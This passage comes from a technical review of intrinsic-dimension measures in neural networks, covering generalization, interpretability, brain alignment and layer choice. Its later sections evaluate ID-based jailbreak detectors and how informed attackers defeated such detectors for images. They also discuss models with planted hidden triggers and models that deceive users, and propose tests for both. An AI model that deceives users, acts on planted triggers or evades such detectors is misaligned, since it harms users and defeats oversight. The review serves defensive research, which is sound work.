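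Some evidence points to the same combination in language models. Doimo and colleagues found that adding examples to a prompt raised the mid-layer peak. *Geometry of Decision Making* reports that more examples lowered the ID at the last layer, particularly in the feed-forward terms. On arithmetic problems with up to 50 examples, accuracy generally improved as the last-layer ID fell. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was an exception, and some smaller models got worse after a certain number of examples. The two papers used different prompts and measured different quantities, so a single experiment still needs to show both changes together.

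How low the last hidden layer's ID should be depends on the task. In *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied networks that predict several continuous numbers, such as the forces to apply at a robot's joints. For one simulated robot, the correct outputs had an estimated ID of 5.27. A network whose last hidden layer has an ID of 3.6 can't reproduce them all, because the final linear step can't add dimensions. Networks whose last hidden layer had a lower ID than the correct outputs consistently did worse on new data. When the layer's ID was higher than that of the outputs, reducing it helped mainly if data were scarce or noisy.

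For language models, nobody knows where this level lies, though it is probably much higher than for an image classifier with ten categories.

The neighbourhood scale also matters. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained vision models in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* and found that models with a lower ID were more accurate on ImageNet. This relationship weakened as the neighbourhoods grew, so studies that use different scales could disagree even about the same layer.

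The theoretical paper *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) derives an upper limit on the gap between errors on training data and on new data. The limit is lower when the ID is lower, because a sample of a given size then represents the full distribution more accurately. But the limit also depends on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch distances. A network with a low-dimensional representation could still generalize badly if small differences in that representation led to large differences in its output.

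### A controlled test

To test whether ID distinguishes generalization from memorization, one would need to know how much of each a model had done. The artificial language in Wang and colleagues' second experiment makes this possible. It has 60 words in six classes of ten, and its grammar allows exactly two million six-word strings. A model that knew the grammar perfectly, but not which strings it had trained on, would give each a probability of one in two million. In bits, which use logarithms to base 2, the surprisal of a string would be

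$$\log_2(2 \times 10^6) \approx 20.9.$$

A model that assigned equal probability to all 60 words at every position would have a surprisal of 35.4 bits. A drop from 35.4 towards 20.9 on unseen strings therefore measures generalization. If the surprisal of trained strings falls below 20.9, the model must have stored information about those particular strings.

Wang and colleagues trained three small transformers on this language for a million steps. At first, surprisal fell towards 20.9 bits on both trained and unseen strings. In the two larger models, it then fell further on trained strings and rose on unseen ones. In the smallest model, it stayed close to 20.9 bits on both. The larger models generalized first and memorized later, which is the reverse of grokking.

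They didn't estimate ID, but it would be easy to add. If a falling dimension marks generalization, it should fall in the first phase on both kinds of string. If memorization has its own effect on dimension, the estimates for trained and unseen strings should diverge in the second phase, and only in the larger models. The point clouds would need equal numbers of points and the same mix of final words. Measurements would also have to continue long after accuracy levelled off, because Truong found that compression can finish that late.

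Differences in training settings can also make a comparison misleading. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024) examines the dimension of the path a network's parameters take during training, rather than the dimension of its hidden states. For some networks and data sets, the correlation between this dimension and generalization disappeared once the analysis accounted for settings such as the learning rate. Weight decay could create a similar correlation in studies of hidden states, since it can lower the ID and improve generalization separately. Comparing runs that differ only in their random seed would avoid this problem.

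For natural text, researchers could train two models on the same data, except for a set of test passages that are each randomly assigned to only one model. Comparing a passage's ID in the two models would then show how training on the passage affects its ID, since the wording is the same. Researchers could also use this design to test Arnold's result by pairing passages that have equal surprisal but different IDs in the model that wasn't trained on them, then checking which ones the other model can reproduce word for word.

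## What dimension adds to interpretability

A falling ID estimate may be a sign that a model has learned a general rule, but it doesn't show what the rule is. Interpretability researchers study what a model's hidden states represent and how the model uses them. In a few cases, they have worked out the shape of a representation by other means, so we can check how much a dimension estimate could have revealed.

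### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle. They grouped similar dictionary directions from sparse autoencoders, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes.

A circle has an ID of 1 and a linear dimension of 2. The hidden states also vary in how strongly they represent a weekday, which changes their distance from the centre. With this variation, the shape is closer to a cone, which has an ID of 2 and a linear dimension of 3. A reader given only these numbers could not tell that the points are weekdays or that they are in calendar order.

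The numbers also don't show whether the model uses the circle. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They replaced the day's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the hidden state to its average. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama 3, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions correctly.

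Even the weekday ring's ID of 1 is in dispute. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved a weekday's hidden state around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured each step's effect at layer 28. Steps near one of the seven days had small effects, and steps between days had large ones. If positions between two days stood for times of day, moving halfway to the next day should change the model's predicted hour for an event. That move changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute, while a step of the same size off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

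Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model represents seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle, and a set of separate points has an intrinsic dimension of 0. The evidence from sensitivity is inconclusive because, as they acknowledge, the cause of the insensitive regions is still unclear, but the test with times of day doesn't depend on that evidence.

An ID estimator would be unlikely to settle the matter. Gupta and colleagues also collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. In the plane of the ring, the hidden states for any one day were spread out by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart. Most of this spread came from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. The preceding text also changes the hidden state in many directions outside the plane. An ID estimate for these excerpts would therefore mostly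 reflect differences in the preceding text, whether or not the days formed a ring.

Even researchers who know the exact shape of a representation can infer the wrong computation from it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converting 14 to February, although a half turn around a circle of months would give the same answer. When they copied the model's internal representation of the sum from an addition problem into a question about months, the model named the matching month about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. The addition takes place at layer 18, but a circle for the answer doesn't reliably appear until layers 22 to 25. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, because the model can represent the starting day or month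 on a circle without using that circle to do the addition.

### Counting the characters in a line

Many text files break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a model must track how many characters the line has so far, although it reads tokens rather than characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The researchers averaged the hidden states after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 characters and found that the averages form a twisting curve. The curve's intrinsic dimension is 1, since the count alone specifies a point on it. Its linear dimension is about 6, the number of principal components that capture 95% of the variance.

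The curve clearly affects the model's behaviour. Removing its main directions from an early layer made the model's predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line.

The ID does not show what the model does next. The model also represents the line width as a curve, and attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other when the space left on the line falls within a certain range. Together, several heads with different ranges give a precise estimate of that space. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. Working this out took a dictionary of 10 million features and much manual analysis. Gurnee and colleagues warn that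 the approach takes a lot of resources and works best for quantities that researchers already know how to describe.

They also recognized the ID of 1 from the curve, without an estimator. TwoNN would probably fail on the 150 averages because it assumes that points are scattered at random. These points lie in sequence along a curve, and each has a neighbour on either side at a similar distance. If the farther neighbour were always 2% farther away than the nearer one, TwoNN would estimate an ID of about 50.

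Having the expected shape doesn't guarantee correct behaviour either. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares a model fine-tuned to break lines correctly with one fine-tuned to match an ideal helix. The helix-tuned model fitted the helix better over counts from 20 to 300 ($R^2$ of 0.34 versus 0.19), but its line-breaking error was larger (7.3 characters versus 4.6).

### A dip where others found a peak

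Most studies use the layer profile to find where in the model something changes, and other methods are then needed to show what changes. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematical reasoning in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B solve 50 grade-school problems and kept the hidden states for up to 30 generated tokens per problem, so each layer had at most 1,500 points. Levina and Bickel's estimator, with 20 neighbours, gave lower dimension estimates in the middle layers than in the outer ones.

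To find out what the middle layers do, Zhang and colleagues used sequences that follow the same pattern with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". In roughly those layers, the hidden states for the two sets of words were more alike, and a classifier trained on one set was better at recognizing the patterns in the other, while the individual words became harder to identify. The researchers interpret the low dimension as a compact representation of abstract rules.

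Cheng, Doimo and colleagues had linked abstract processing in the middle layers to high dimension. The model family doesn't explain the conflict, because Baroni and colleagues found that dimension also peaked in the middle layers of a Qwen model when they used the last tokens of 100-word Wikipedia passages. The choice of points may matter more. Tokens from one solution share much of their context, so many of a point's 20 neighbours could come from the same solution. But dimension has also peaked in the middle layers when all the points came from a single text, so that can't be the whole explanation.

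Both groups needed classifiers to identify the abstract content, and both found it in the middle layers. A change in dimension may therefore be a good reason to examine a layer, but the direction of the change is a poor guide to what the layer does. Zhang and colleagues' evidence for the link is also indirect, because they estimated ID on mathematics problems but tested for rules on the word sequences.

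They also removed attention heads from a Gemma model. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell fastest when they started with the heads that scored highest for combining information with other heads. This is evidence that those heads matter for reasoning. We learn little about dimension from this result, because the score wasn't based on ID and they didn't estimate ID again after removing the heads.

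### Predicting human brain activity

The middle layers of language models predict human brain activity better than the last layers do. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) tested whether ID could help explain this. They used fMRI recordings, which measure changes in blood oxygen, of three people who listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. For each layer of a model, they trained a linear regression to predict activity at each point in the brain from the layer's hidden states for the words the person heard. A layer's score was the correlation between predicted and measured activity on stories not used in training. They estimated ID separately, from 10,000 short texts in the Pile.

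In five of six language models, the rank correlation between a layer's intrinsic dimension and its score was between 0.82 and 0.94. In the sixth, the smallest Pythia model, it was 0.33 and not significant. Recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine other people gave correlations of 0.82 to 0.97. A layer's ability to predict the next word was a worse guide to its score, because that ability kept improving up to the last layer.

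Any two quantities that rise and then fall with depth will be correlated, so these figures are weaker evidence than they look. The results from training are more persuasive. As a Pythia model trained, the layer with the highest ID changed and ended up close to the layer that best predicted brain activity.

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello also fine-tuned WavLM, a speech model, up to its ninth layer to predict the fMRI responses, and then measured its ID again. Its predictions improved, its ID rose, and a linear regression could recover more word meaning from its hidden states. Few studies measure ID again after changing a model. Even the experiments that steered a model's writing towards another genre measured ID only on separately rewritten texts.

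In a control experiment, the same layer was trained to match Llama-3's hidden states for the same speech. The score and the amount of word meaning the layer represented rose again, but its ID did not. Training can therefore raise ID, but a model can also learn to represent more meaning without a rise in ID.

In another experiment, researchers tested whether high ID alone can predict brain activity. They gave each word a random vector and passed it through random functions to produce point clouds of increasing ID. The prediction score levelled off at about 0.04, while layers of trained models with lower ID scored above 0.1. The researchers conclude that high ID is probably a by-product of learning rich features of language, some of which happen to help predict brain activity.

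In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) gave language models written descriptions of photographs and used the hidden states to predict activity in visual areas of the brain in eight people who looked at the photographs. In the two best models, prediction was most accurate just after the last group of layers with high intrinsic dimension, rather than at the peak.

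The best-matching layer also depended on the brain area. Bavaresco and colleagues compared which photographs the brain and the models represented as similar. Areas that respond to faces and bodies matched the layers just after the high-ID phase, while the area for places matched much later layers. The researchers did not alter the models, so these results are correlational.

### Choosing layers to probe, prune or fine-tune

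Training a probe, shrinking a model or looking for signs of a false answer requires choosing which layers to use. In the six language models of the podcast study, the layer with the highest ID was on average 1.3 layers away from the best layer for fMRI, while the middle layer, the simplest choice, was 3.3 layers away. For the electrode recordings, the averages were 1.0 and 2.7. The ID estimate thus added information beyond depth, and it required no labels or brain recordings.

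A linear measure tracked the brain score about as well as ID did. For one participant and four of the models, the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance had correlations of 0.86 to 0.96 with the brain score, compared with 0.86 to 0.95 for ID. The participation ratio also correlated well with the score in three OPT models, but its correlation in Pythia was −0.05. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello still favour ID, partly because the linear measures correlated poorly with the results of probes for meaning.

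The entropy of the eigenvalues can also be computed without labels, and without choosing a neighbourhood scale. Skean and colleagues used it in a study of 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. The best intermediate layer beat the last by 2% to 16% on average. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.43 between the entropy of a prompt's tokens in Llama 3 and performance on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, which is moderate but not strong enough to pick a single layer with confidence.

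Using ID to decide how to change a model is harder to justify. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* suggests pruning the final layers most, because their ID estimates are lowest. It also suggests a rank of 20 to 30 for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that limits each weight update to a few directions. The rank is the number of these directions, so it is a linear dimension. Linear dimension can be much larger than ID, as with the curve of character counts, so a rank based on ID could be too small, especially since the estimates are probably already too low.

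A linear count fits such decisions better. In *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, Kim (2026) counted the principal components needed to reconstruct the activations inside each feed-forward layer of 58 models. This is a linear dimension, although the title calls it intrinsic. It was usually highest in the middle layers, with similar profiles for English and Chinese text. Kim used the profile to divide a fixed number of parameters unevenly between layers. In tests based on four models, the benefit was related to how uneven the original model's profile was, and it persisted through further fine-tuning.

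ID is most useful when a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for, because the estimates need only unlabelled text and can narrow dozens of layers down to a few. They save labelled data more than computing time. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello needed a few hours per model for the dimension estimates and about one hour per model for each probing task. They acknowledge the main objection, that ID counts the degrees of freedom in a data set without identifying them. A peak could reflect syntax, topic or the variety of final words, and two layers with the same estimate could represent different things. A probe tests for something specific, although a model may not use everything that a probe can find.

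The most direct way to check a choice of layer is to intervene at that layer. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) trains a readout to pick a layer, injects information there, and measures how much more probable the answer becomes. In an 8-billion-parameter model, injecting at the chosen layers gave 2.5 to 3 times as much improvement as injecting at the last layer, for the same disturbance to the model's predictions. On a control set with a 70-billion-parameter model, however, the readout picked the last layer, although layer 55 was best.

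## Detecting hostile prompts by their dimension

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give an answer it would normally refuse. Some wrap the request in a role play, some put it into code or a rare language, and some add a string of odd characters. Because such prompts are unusual text, their hidden states may lie in regions where the local intrinsic dimension differs from that of ordinary prompts. A detector that measures this dimension could flag them before the model writes anything.

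### From altered images to prompts

Researchers first tried the idea on image classifiers. Changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) estimated the local ID of each image at every layer from its distances to a small batch of normal images. Altered images had significantly higher local ID, and a logistic regression on these values could tell them apart from normal images.

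A small example shows why the estimate might rise. Suppose that normal images lie on a flat sheet and that an image's two nearest neighbours are 3 and 4 units away. The local estimate from two neighbours is one divided by the logarithm of the ratio of those distances, or about 3.5. If the image moves 10 units straight off the sheet, its neighbours are 10.44 and 10.77 units away, and the estimate rises to 32 because the two distances are now nearly equal. A high local ID can therefore simply mean that a point is isolated, and a detector that used the plain distance to the nearest neighbours might do as well.

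The method had limits even for images. Lu, Chen and Yu's *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (2018) found it ineffective against images altered to attack a different network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed that attackers who knew about such a detector could defeat it.

Unusual inputs don't always have a higher dimension. *GradID* (2025) hypothesizes that gradients, which describe how each of a network's parameters affects its error on an input, have a lower ID for altered images than for normal ones.

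### One ID estimate per layer

Viswanathan and colleagues built a similar detector for prompts, but with single-text clouds. They ran each prompt through Llama 3 and used GRIDE to estimate its ID at every layer. A logistic regression then turned the layer profile into a probability:

$$P(\text{hostile}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-w_0-\sum_\ell w_\ell\,\hat d_\ell\right)},$$

where $\hat d_\ell$ is the estimate at layer $\ell$ and training sets the weights $w$. The classifier thus has only about 30 numbers to work with, and no direct access to the words.

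They used three public collections, which they call MALICIOUS, JAILBREAK and ATTACK. From each they took 3,000 hostile and 3,000 benign prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens. They trained on 80% of the prompts and tested on the rest, and repeated this for five random splits. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

They compared the result with those of two guardrail models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which are language models trained to recognize unsafe text. They trained a second logistic regression on entropy, using the Tuned Lens, which converts each layer's hidden states into predictions of the next token. The feature for each layer is the entropy of these predictions, averaged over all the tokens in the prompt.

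| Collection | ID profile | Entropy | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALICIOUS | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| JAILBREAK | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| ATTACK | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

On ATTACK, accuracy rose sharply as the classifier was given data from the first few layers, and it reached about 85% with either feature by the middle of the model. A detector could therefore stop a prompt before the model had finished processing it.

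### An uneven comparison

The gap between the ID classifier and the guardrails is hard to interpret because the classifier had 4,800 labelled examples from the collection it was tested on, while the guardrails had none. People who write jailbreaks often reuse a template, so a random split can also put variants of one prompt in both the training and the test set. The guardrails may also have been built for a different task. Llama Guard sorts prompts by the kind of prohibited content they contain, and a prompt that tells a model to ignore its instructions may contain none. A fairer comparison would be with another simple classifier, such as one that uses word counts, trained on the same 4,800 prompts.

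Another problem with ATTACK is that its jailbreaks and benign texts differ in genre. Its source contains only jailbreaks, so Viswanathan and colleagues took the benign texts from the Pile. A classifier can therefore do well by distinguishing instructions to a chatbot from web pages, code and scientific papers. ID estimates could well support this distinction, since they differ between genres of harmless text.

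The classifier could also be relying on prompt length, because Viswanathan and colleagues didn't cut these prompts to equal length as they had for their study of surprisal. If the hostile prompts in a collection tend to be longer, that difference could affect the dimension estimates the classifier uses. Cutting all the prompts to 500 tokens would rule this out.

Many real prompts are much shorter than the recommended minimum of 500 tokens. For prompts of 100 to 200 tokens, the ID classifier's accuracy was 0.89 on ATTACK, 0.79 on MALICIOUS and 0.60 on JAILBREAK.

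The JAILBREAK results are also puzzling. The ID classifier scored only 0.68 on prompts of 400 to 500 tokens but 0.92 on those of 500 to 1,000, although a few more tokens should improve the estimates only slightly. Entropy fell from between 0.88 and 0.98 on the shorter prompts to 0.65 on the longer ones. The longer prompts may differ in ways other than length, which could explain these results. But both changes would disappear if the paper had accidentally swapped the two scores for long JAILBREAK prompts. This is a guess, but it matters because JAILBREAK is the only collection on which ID clearly beats entropy.

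It is also unclear how much ID and entropy overlap as features. In Llama, the correlation between a prompt's ID and its Tuned Lens entropy was about −0.5 around layer 20 and became positive only in the late layers, even though ID tends to follow surprisal. Viswanathan and colleagues call the features complementary, and a classifier trained on both could test this. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) found that average entropy separates jailbreaks from benign prompts rather poorly, and that the trend in entropy from token to token works better. The high scores for average entropy on MALICIOUS and ATTACK may therefore be partly due to those datasets.

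The best evidence that the ID classifier learned something general is a transfer test. Viswanathan and colleagues trained it on one collection, using the layers up to 15, and tested it on the other two. They describe the transfer as robust, particularly from MALICIOUS and ATTACK. A classifier that had learned only the quirks of one collection would not transfer. It could still have learned quirks that all three collections share, for instance if the hostile prompts are mostly role-play scripts and the benign ones are not. A harder test would use pairs of prompts with the same script, one asking for something dangerous and the other for a cake recipe.

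### A detector outside the model

Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a higher accuracy, about 99%, in *CurvaLID*. They train a small separate network to tell which of four benign data sets a prompt comes from, rather than measuring the hidden states of the model they want to protect. The small network turns each prompt into a single vector, and the detector estimates the vector's local ID from its nearest neighbours.

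Their estimator compares the average distance to the neighbours, $m$, with the distance to the farthest one, $w$:

$$\hat d = \frac{m}{w-m}.$$

If points fill a $d$-dimensional ball of radius $w$ evenly, their average distance from the centre is $w\,d/(d+1)$, and the formula returns $d$. For example, an average distance of 9 and a maximum of 10 give an estimate of 9. The paper's pseudocode uses this formula, but the definition in its main text has an extra factor equal to the number of neighbours, so the absolute values of the reported estimates are uncertain. They average 3.5 for benign prompts and 19.5 for hostile ones.

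The detector also uses a measure that Yung and colleagues call text curvature. For consecutive words with vectors $u$ and $v$ at an angle $\theta$, it is

$$\frac{\theta}{1/\|u\| + 1/\|v\|}.$$

The curvature measure is large when the direction changes sharply from word to word, but also when the vectors are long, so it isn't curvature in the usual geometric sense. On average, it was at least 30% higher for hostile prompts. A second small network combines the local intrinsic dimension (ID) with the average curvature at two layers. Local ID alone gave an accuracy of 0.958, curvature alone about 0.78, and the combination 0.992.

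Yung and colleagues also tried estimates based on the tokens within each prompt, as Viswanathan and colleagues did, and found them of little use. The average local ID of the tokens was around 10 for most data sets, benign or hostile, and a token's nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and words such as "the". A single estimate for the whole prompt mainly followed the prompt's length, with a correlation of 0.92. These estimates came from RoBERTa's word vectors, not from all the layers of a large model, so they don't refute the earlier result, but they make the lack of a control for length more worrying.

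The 99% comes from 1,200 benign and 1,319 hostile prompts. The benign ones are exam questions and ordinary requests, with a median length of only 106 characters. The hostile ones come from four sources, and some of these are easy to recognize for reasons unrelated to intent:

- 349 prompts are harmful requests that all end in the same string of odd characters, so a detector only has to recognize that string.
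- 300 are mathematical word problems, reworded to make a model miscalculate. The benign prompts include no matching set of unaltered problems, so the detector might flag those too.

A test in nine other languages has a similar flaw. The detector reached 0.994, but the benign prompts came from the same English data sets as before, so it could have succeeded by flagging everything that wasn't in English.

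When Yung and colleagues trained the system on two of the benign data sets and tested it on the other two, it wrongly flagged about 6% of the benign prompts, up from 1.6%. When they replaced the final network with methods that need no hostile examples for training, overall accuracy fell to about 0.91.

The test set therefore shows only that the detector can separate these hostile collections from these benign ones. Even if it did equally well on varied prompts, the high local ID would be a property of the small network's vectors. That network learned only to sort benign prompts, so it may place anything unfamiliar far from all of them, like the image that moved off the sheet.

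### Following a prompt through the layers

Other detectors use a prompt's neighbours without estimating a dimension. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, start with 800 benign prompts and 800 openly harmful requests. To test a new prompt, they rank all 1,600 at each layer by how close their last-token hidden states are to that of the new prompt, and record the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. This average should stay low at every layer for a benign prompt, whereas a jailbreak tends to start near the harmful requests and move towards the benign prompts in later layers, as the model becomes ready to comply. An anomaly detector trained only on benign prompts flags unusual sequences of these averages across layers.

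Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to make a bomb-shaped cake. A detector that reacts to alarming words would block many legitimate questions about medicine, crime or security. On Llama 2, with the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary benign prompts, their detector caught 95% of jailbreaks and flagged 2% of the harmless prompts that look harmful. Seven other detectors flagged 3% to 55% of these.

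The 2% figure is probably optimistic for other kinds of prompt, because a quarter of the benign reference prompts came from the same benchmark as the test prompts, and all the jailbreaks in this comparison came from one attack method. But the reference prompts can't fully explain the result. Adding similar examples to the other detectors' training data usually reduced their false alarms, but most of them then caught fewer jailbreaks.

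The method also held up fairly well against attackers who knew how it worked, catching 76% of their jailbreaks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna, while four other detectors caught 28% or less. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may succeed. Neither Viswanathan and colleagues nor Yung and colleagues report a test against informed attackers, which is a serious omission given what happened with images.

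Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a jailbreak prompt's hidden states are often mixed in with those of benign prompts, but that the answer's hidden states drift towards a harmful region as it is generated. Their system, TrajGuard, therefore monitors the answer as the model writes it. If the drift persists for several tokens, the system pauses and uses a language model to judge whether the text is harmful.

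The system needs the judge to keep false alarms low. On harmless prompts, many of them about sensitive topics, the full system raised Vicuna's false-alarm rate by 1 percentage point. Without the judge, the increase was 18.4 points. The geometry helps decide when to look more closely, but a model still has to read the text to tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one on a similar subject.

### How many alarms would be true

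All these tests used about as many hostile prompts as benign ones, or at least similar numbers of each. In practice, hostile prompts are likely to be rare, which makes false alarms much more important. If a share $p$ of prompts is hostile, and a detector flags a share $t$ of the hostile prompts and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

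Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95% of hostile prompts and 95% of harmless ones, and one prompt in 1,000 is hostile. Among 100,000 prompts, 100 are hostile, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless prompts, which is 4,995. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged prompts, or about 2%, are hostile.

A stricter threshold helps, but the detector then misses more attacks. Zhang and colleagues report how many jailbreaks from one attack method their detector catches at several false-alarm rates. For 100,000 prompts with 100 hostile ones, their figures would mean:

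| Harmless prompts flagged | Hostile prompts caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19 of 100 | 100 | 16% |
| 1% | 74 of 100 | 999 | 7% |
| 5% | 93 of 100 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 10% | 95 of 100 | 9,990 | 1% |

A detector that catches 95% of attacks can flag at most about one harmless prompt in 1,000 if half of its alarms are to be true. The published tests of ID are too small to measure a rate that low. Each split in the study by Viswanathan and colleagues had about 600 harmless test prompts, so a detector with that rate would flag, on average, fewer than one of them.

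A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if each alarm triggers a low-compute second check instead of a refusal. In the example, the second check would run on about 5% of all prompts, but not on the five attacks that the first detector missed.

### Hidden triggers and deceptive behaviour

A more serious gap is that the ID studies described here did not test two ways in which a model can itself be untrustworthy. It may have a hidden trigger, a word or phrase that someone planted during training to switch it from normal to harmful behaviour, or it may deceive its users in response to ordinary prompts. Good results on jailbreaks are weak evidence about both cases, because jailbreaks are unusual texts and the prompts that lead to these behaviours need not be.

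The intrinsic dimension (ID) of the cloud of hidden states from a single text seems poorly suited to finding a trigger. Five trigger words at the end of a 1,000-token prompt would make up about 0.5% of the points, and the hidden states of all earlier tokens would be the same with or without them, so the estimate could hardly change. A trigger at the start could affect every later hidden state and might be easier to detect. The local ID of the last token avoids averaging over the whole prompt, but it needs a reference collection of similar prompts, and a high value could still mean only that the prompt is rare.

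When a model answers deceptively, the prompt may contain no sign of it. The relevant hidden states are those the model produces while it answers. A classifier trained on hostile and benign prompts has no examples of honest and deceptive answers to learn from.

Researchers could test both cases on models in which they had planted the behaviour. For triggers, they could compare prompts that contain the trigger with prompts of the same length that have an equally rare phrase in its place. For deception, they could compare honest and deceptive answers of equal length to the same questions. In both cases, the baseline should be a classifier trained directly on the hidden states, because it has access to everything from which the ID estimate is computed.

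## Detecting false answers and machine-written text

Language models sometimes hallucinate, giving fluent but false answers. In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) first proposed that these answers have a higher local ID than true ones. They reasoned that a true answer stays close to ordinary human language, while a false one mixes the human-written prompt with the model's own invention, which makes it vary in more directions.

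Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023) had earlier found the opposite pattern for machine-written text. In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, they reported a lower ID in text written by models than in text written by people. The two results are compatible because the previous one concerns clouds made of the last token from each of many texts, while this one concerns clouds made of the tokens in a single text.

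### An answer and its neighbours

Yin and colleagues had Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters answer 2,000 questions from each of four data sets. The models were given a passage containing the answer for questions in CoQA and TyDi QA, but had to answer those in TriviaQA and HotpotQA from memory. The researchers took the hidden state of each answer's last token at one layer, found its 500 nearest neighbours among the other answers from the same data set, and used Levina and Bickel's formula to estimate the intrinsic dimension around it. The neighbours include both true and false answers, so the estimate itself needs no labels.

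A refined version corrects for uneven density. It repeats the estimate with different numbers of neighbours, fits a curve relating the estimate to the distance of the farthest neighbour, and takes the curve's value at distance zero.

The table shows the average AUROC over the four data sets. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing gives 0.5.

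| Method | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Local ID, refined | 0.746 | 0.764 |
| Local ID | 0.737 | 0.751 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.694 | 0.736 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.663 | 0.716 |
| Trained classifier | 0.614 | 0.618 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.540 | 0.576 |

Both entropy methods sample ten answers to each question. Predictive entropy uses the probabilities the model gave them, and semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing. Local ID did better than either, but most of its lead disappeared when the prompt included five worked examples. With those examples, the smaller model's scores on TriviaQA were 0.791 for refined local ID and 0.781 for semantic entropy. On HotpotQA, semantic entropy scored higher for the larger model, at 0.781 to 0.769.

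The method probably does not measure anything local. The 500 neighbours are a quarter of the cloud, and detection kept improving as more neighbours were added, until they included nearly all of the answers. A high value may therefore only mean that an answer is unlike the others, as with the altered photographs.

The estimates also differ more between data sets than between true and false answers. On TriviaQA they averaged 9.4 for true answers and 12.4 for false ones, while on CoQA they averaged 14.5 and 16.6. A threshold that worked on TriviaQA would flag most of the true answers on CoQA as false. However, when Yin and colleagues took the neighbours used for the estimates from a different data set, the AUROC changed by less than 0.04.

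### Choosing the layer automatically

In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the average local ID rose over the early layers and then fell, and detection was most accurate one or two layers after the peak. They therefore used the layer just after the peak. They had seen this pattern on the same four data sets they used for testing, so the rule needed a test on new data.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, found that selecting the layer with the highest ID often gives a layer that is too late in newer models, because the ID of last-token clouds often has a second, higher peak near the output. They propose using the first peak instead. Their method estimates each layer's ID with TwoNN and checks the peaks in layer order. It skips a peak if the estimate soon starts an uninterrupted climb to a higher value within the next seven layers, and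 takes the earliest remaining peak.

This method uses ID only to choose the layer. A small neural network trained on 9,000 labelled answers then judges each hidden state directly. On five question-answering data sets, the average AUROC was 0.725 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.853 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.684 and 0.807 when using the highest-ID layer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects meaning and the later one reflects specific words. This fits the evidence from Osman and colleagues that late peaks can arise when clusters of identical words loosen.

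However, the practical gain is small. Training the network at every layer and keeping the layer with the lowest error on held-out answers gave 0.725 and 0.846. Since the network needs labelled answers anyway, the main saving is time, with about 10 seconds needed instead of 30 for all 32 layers.

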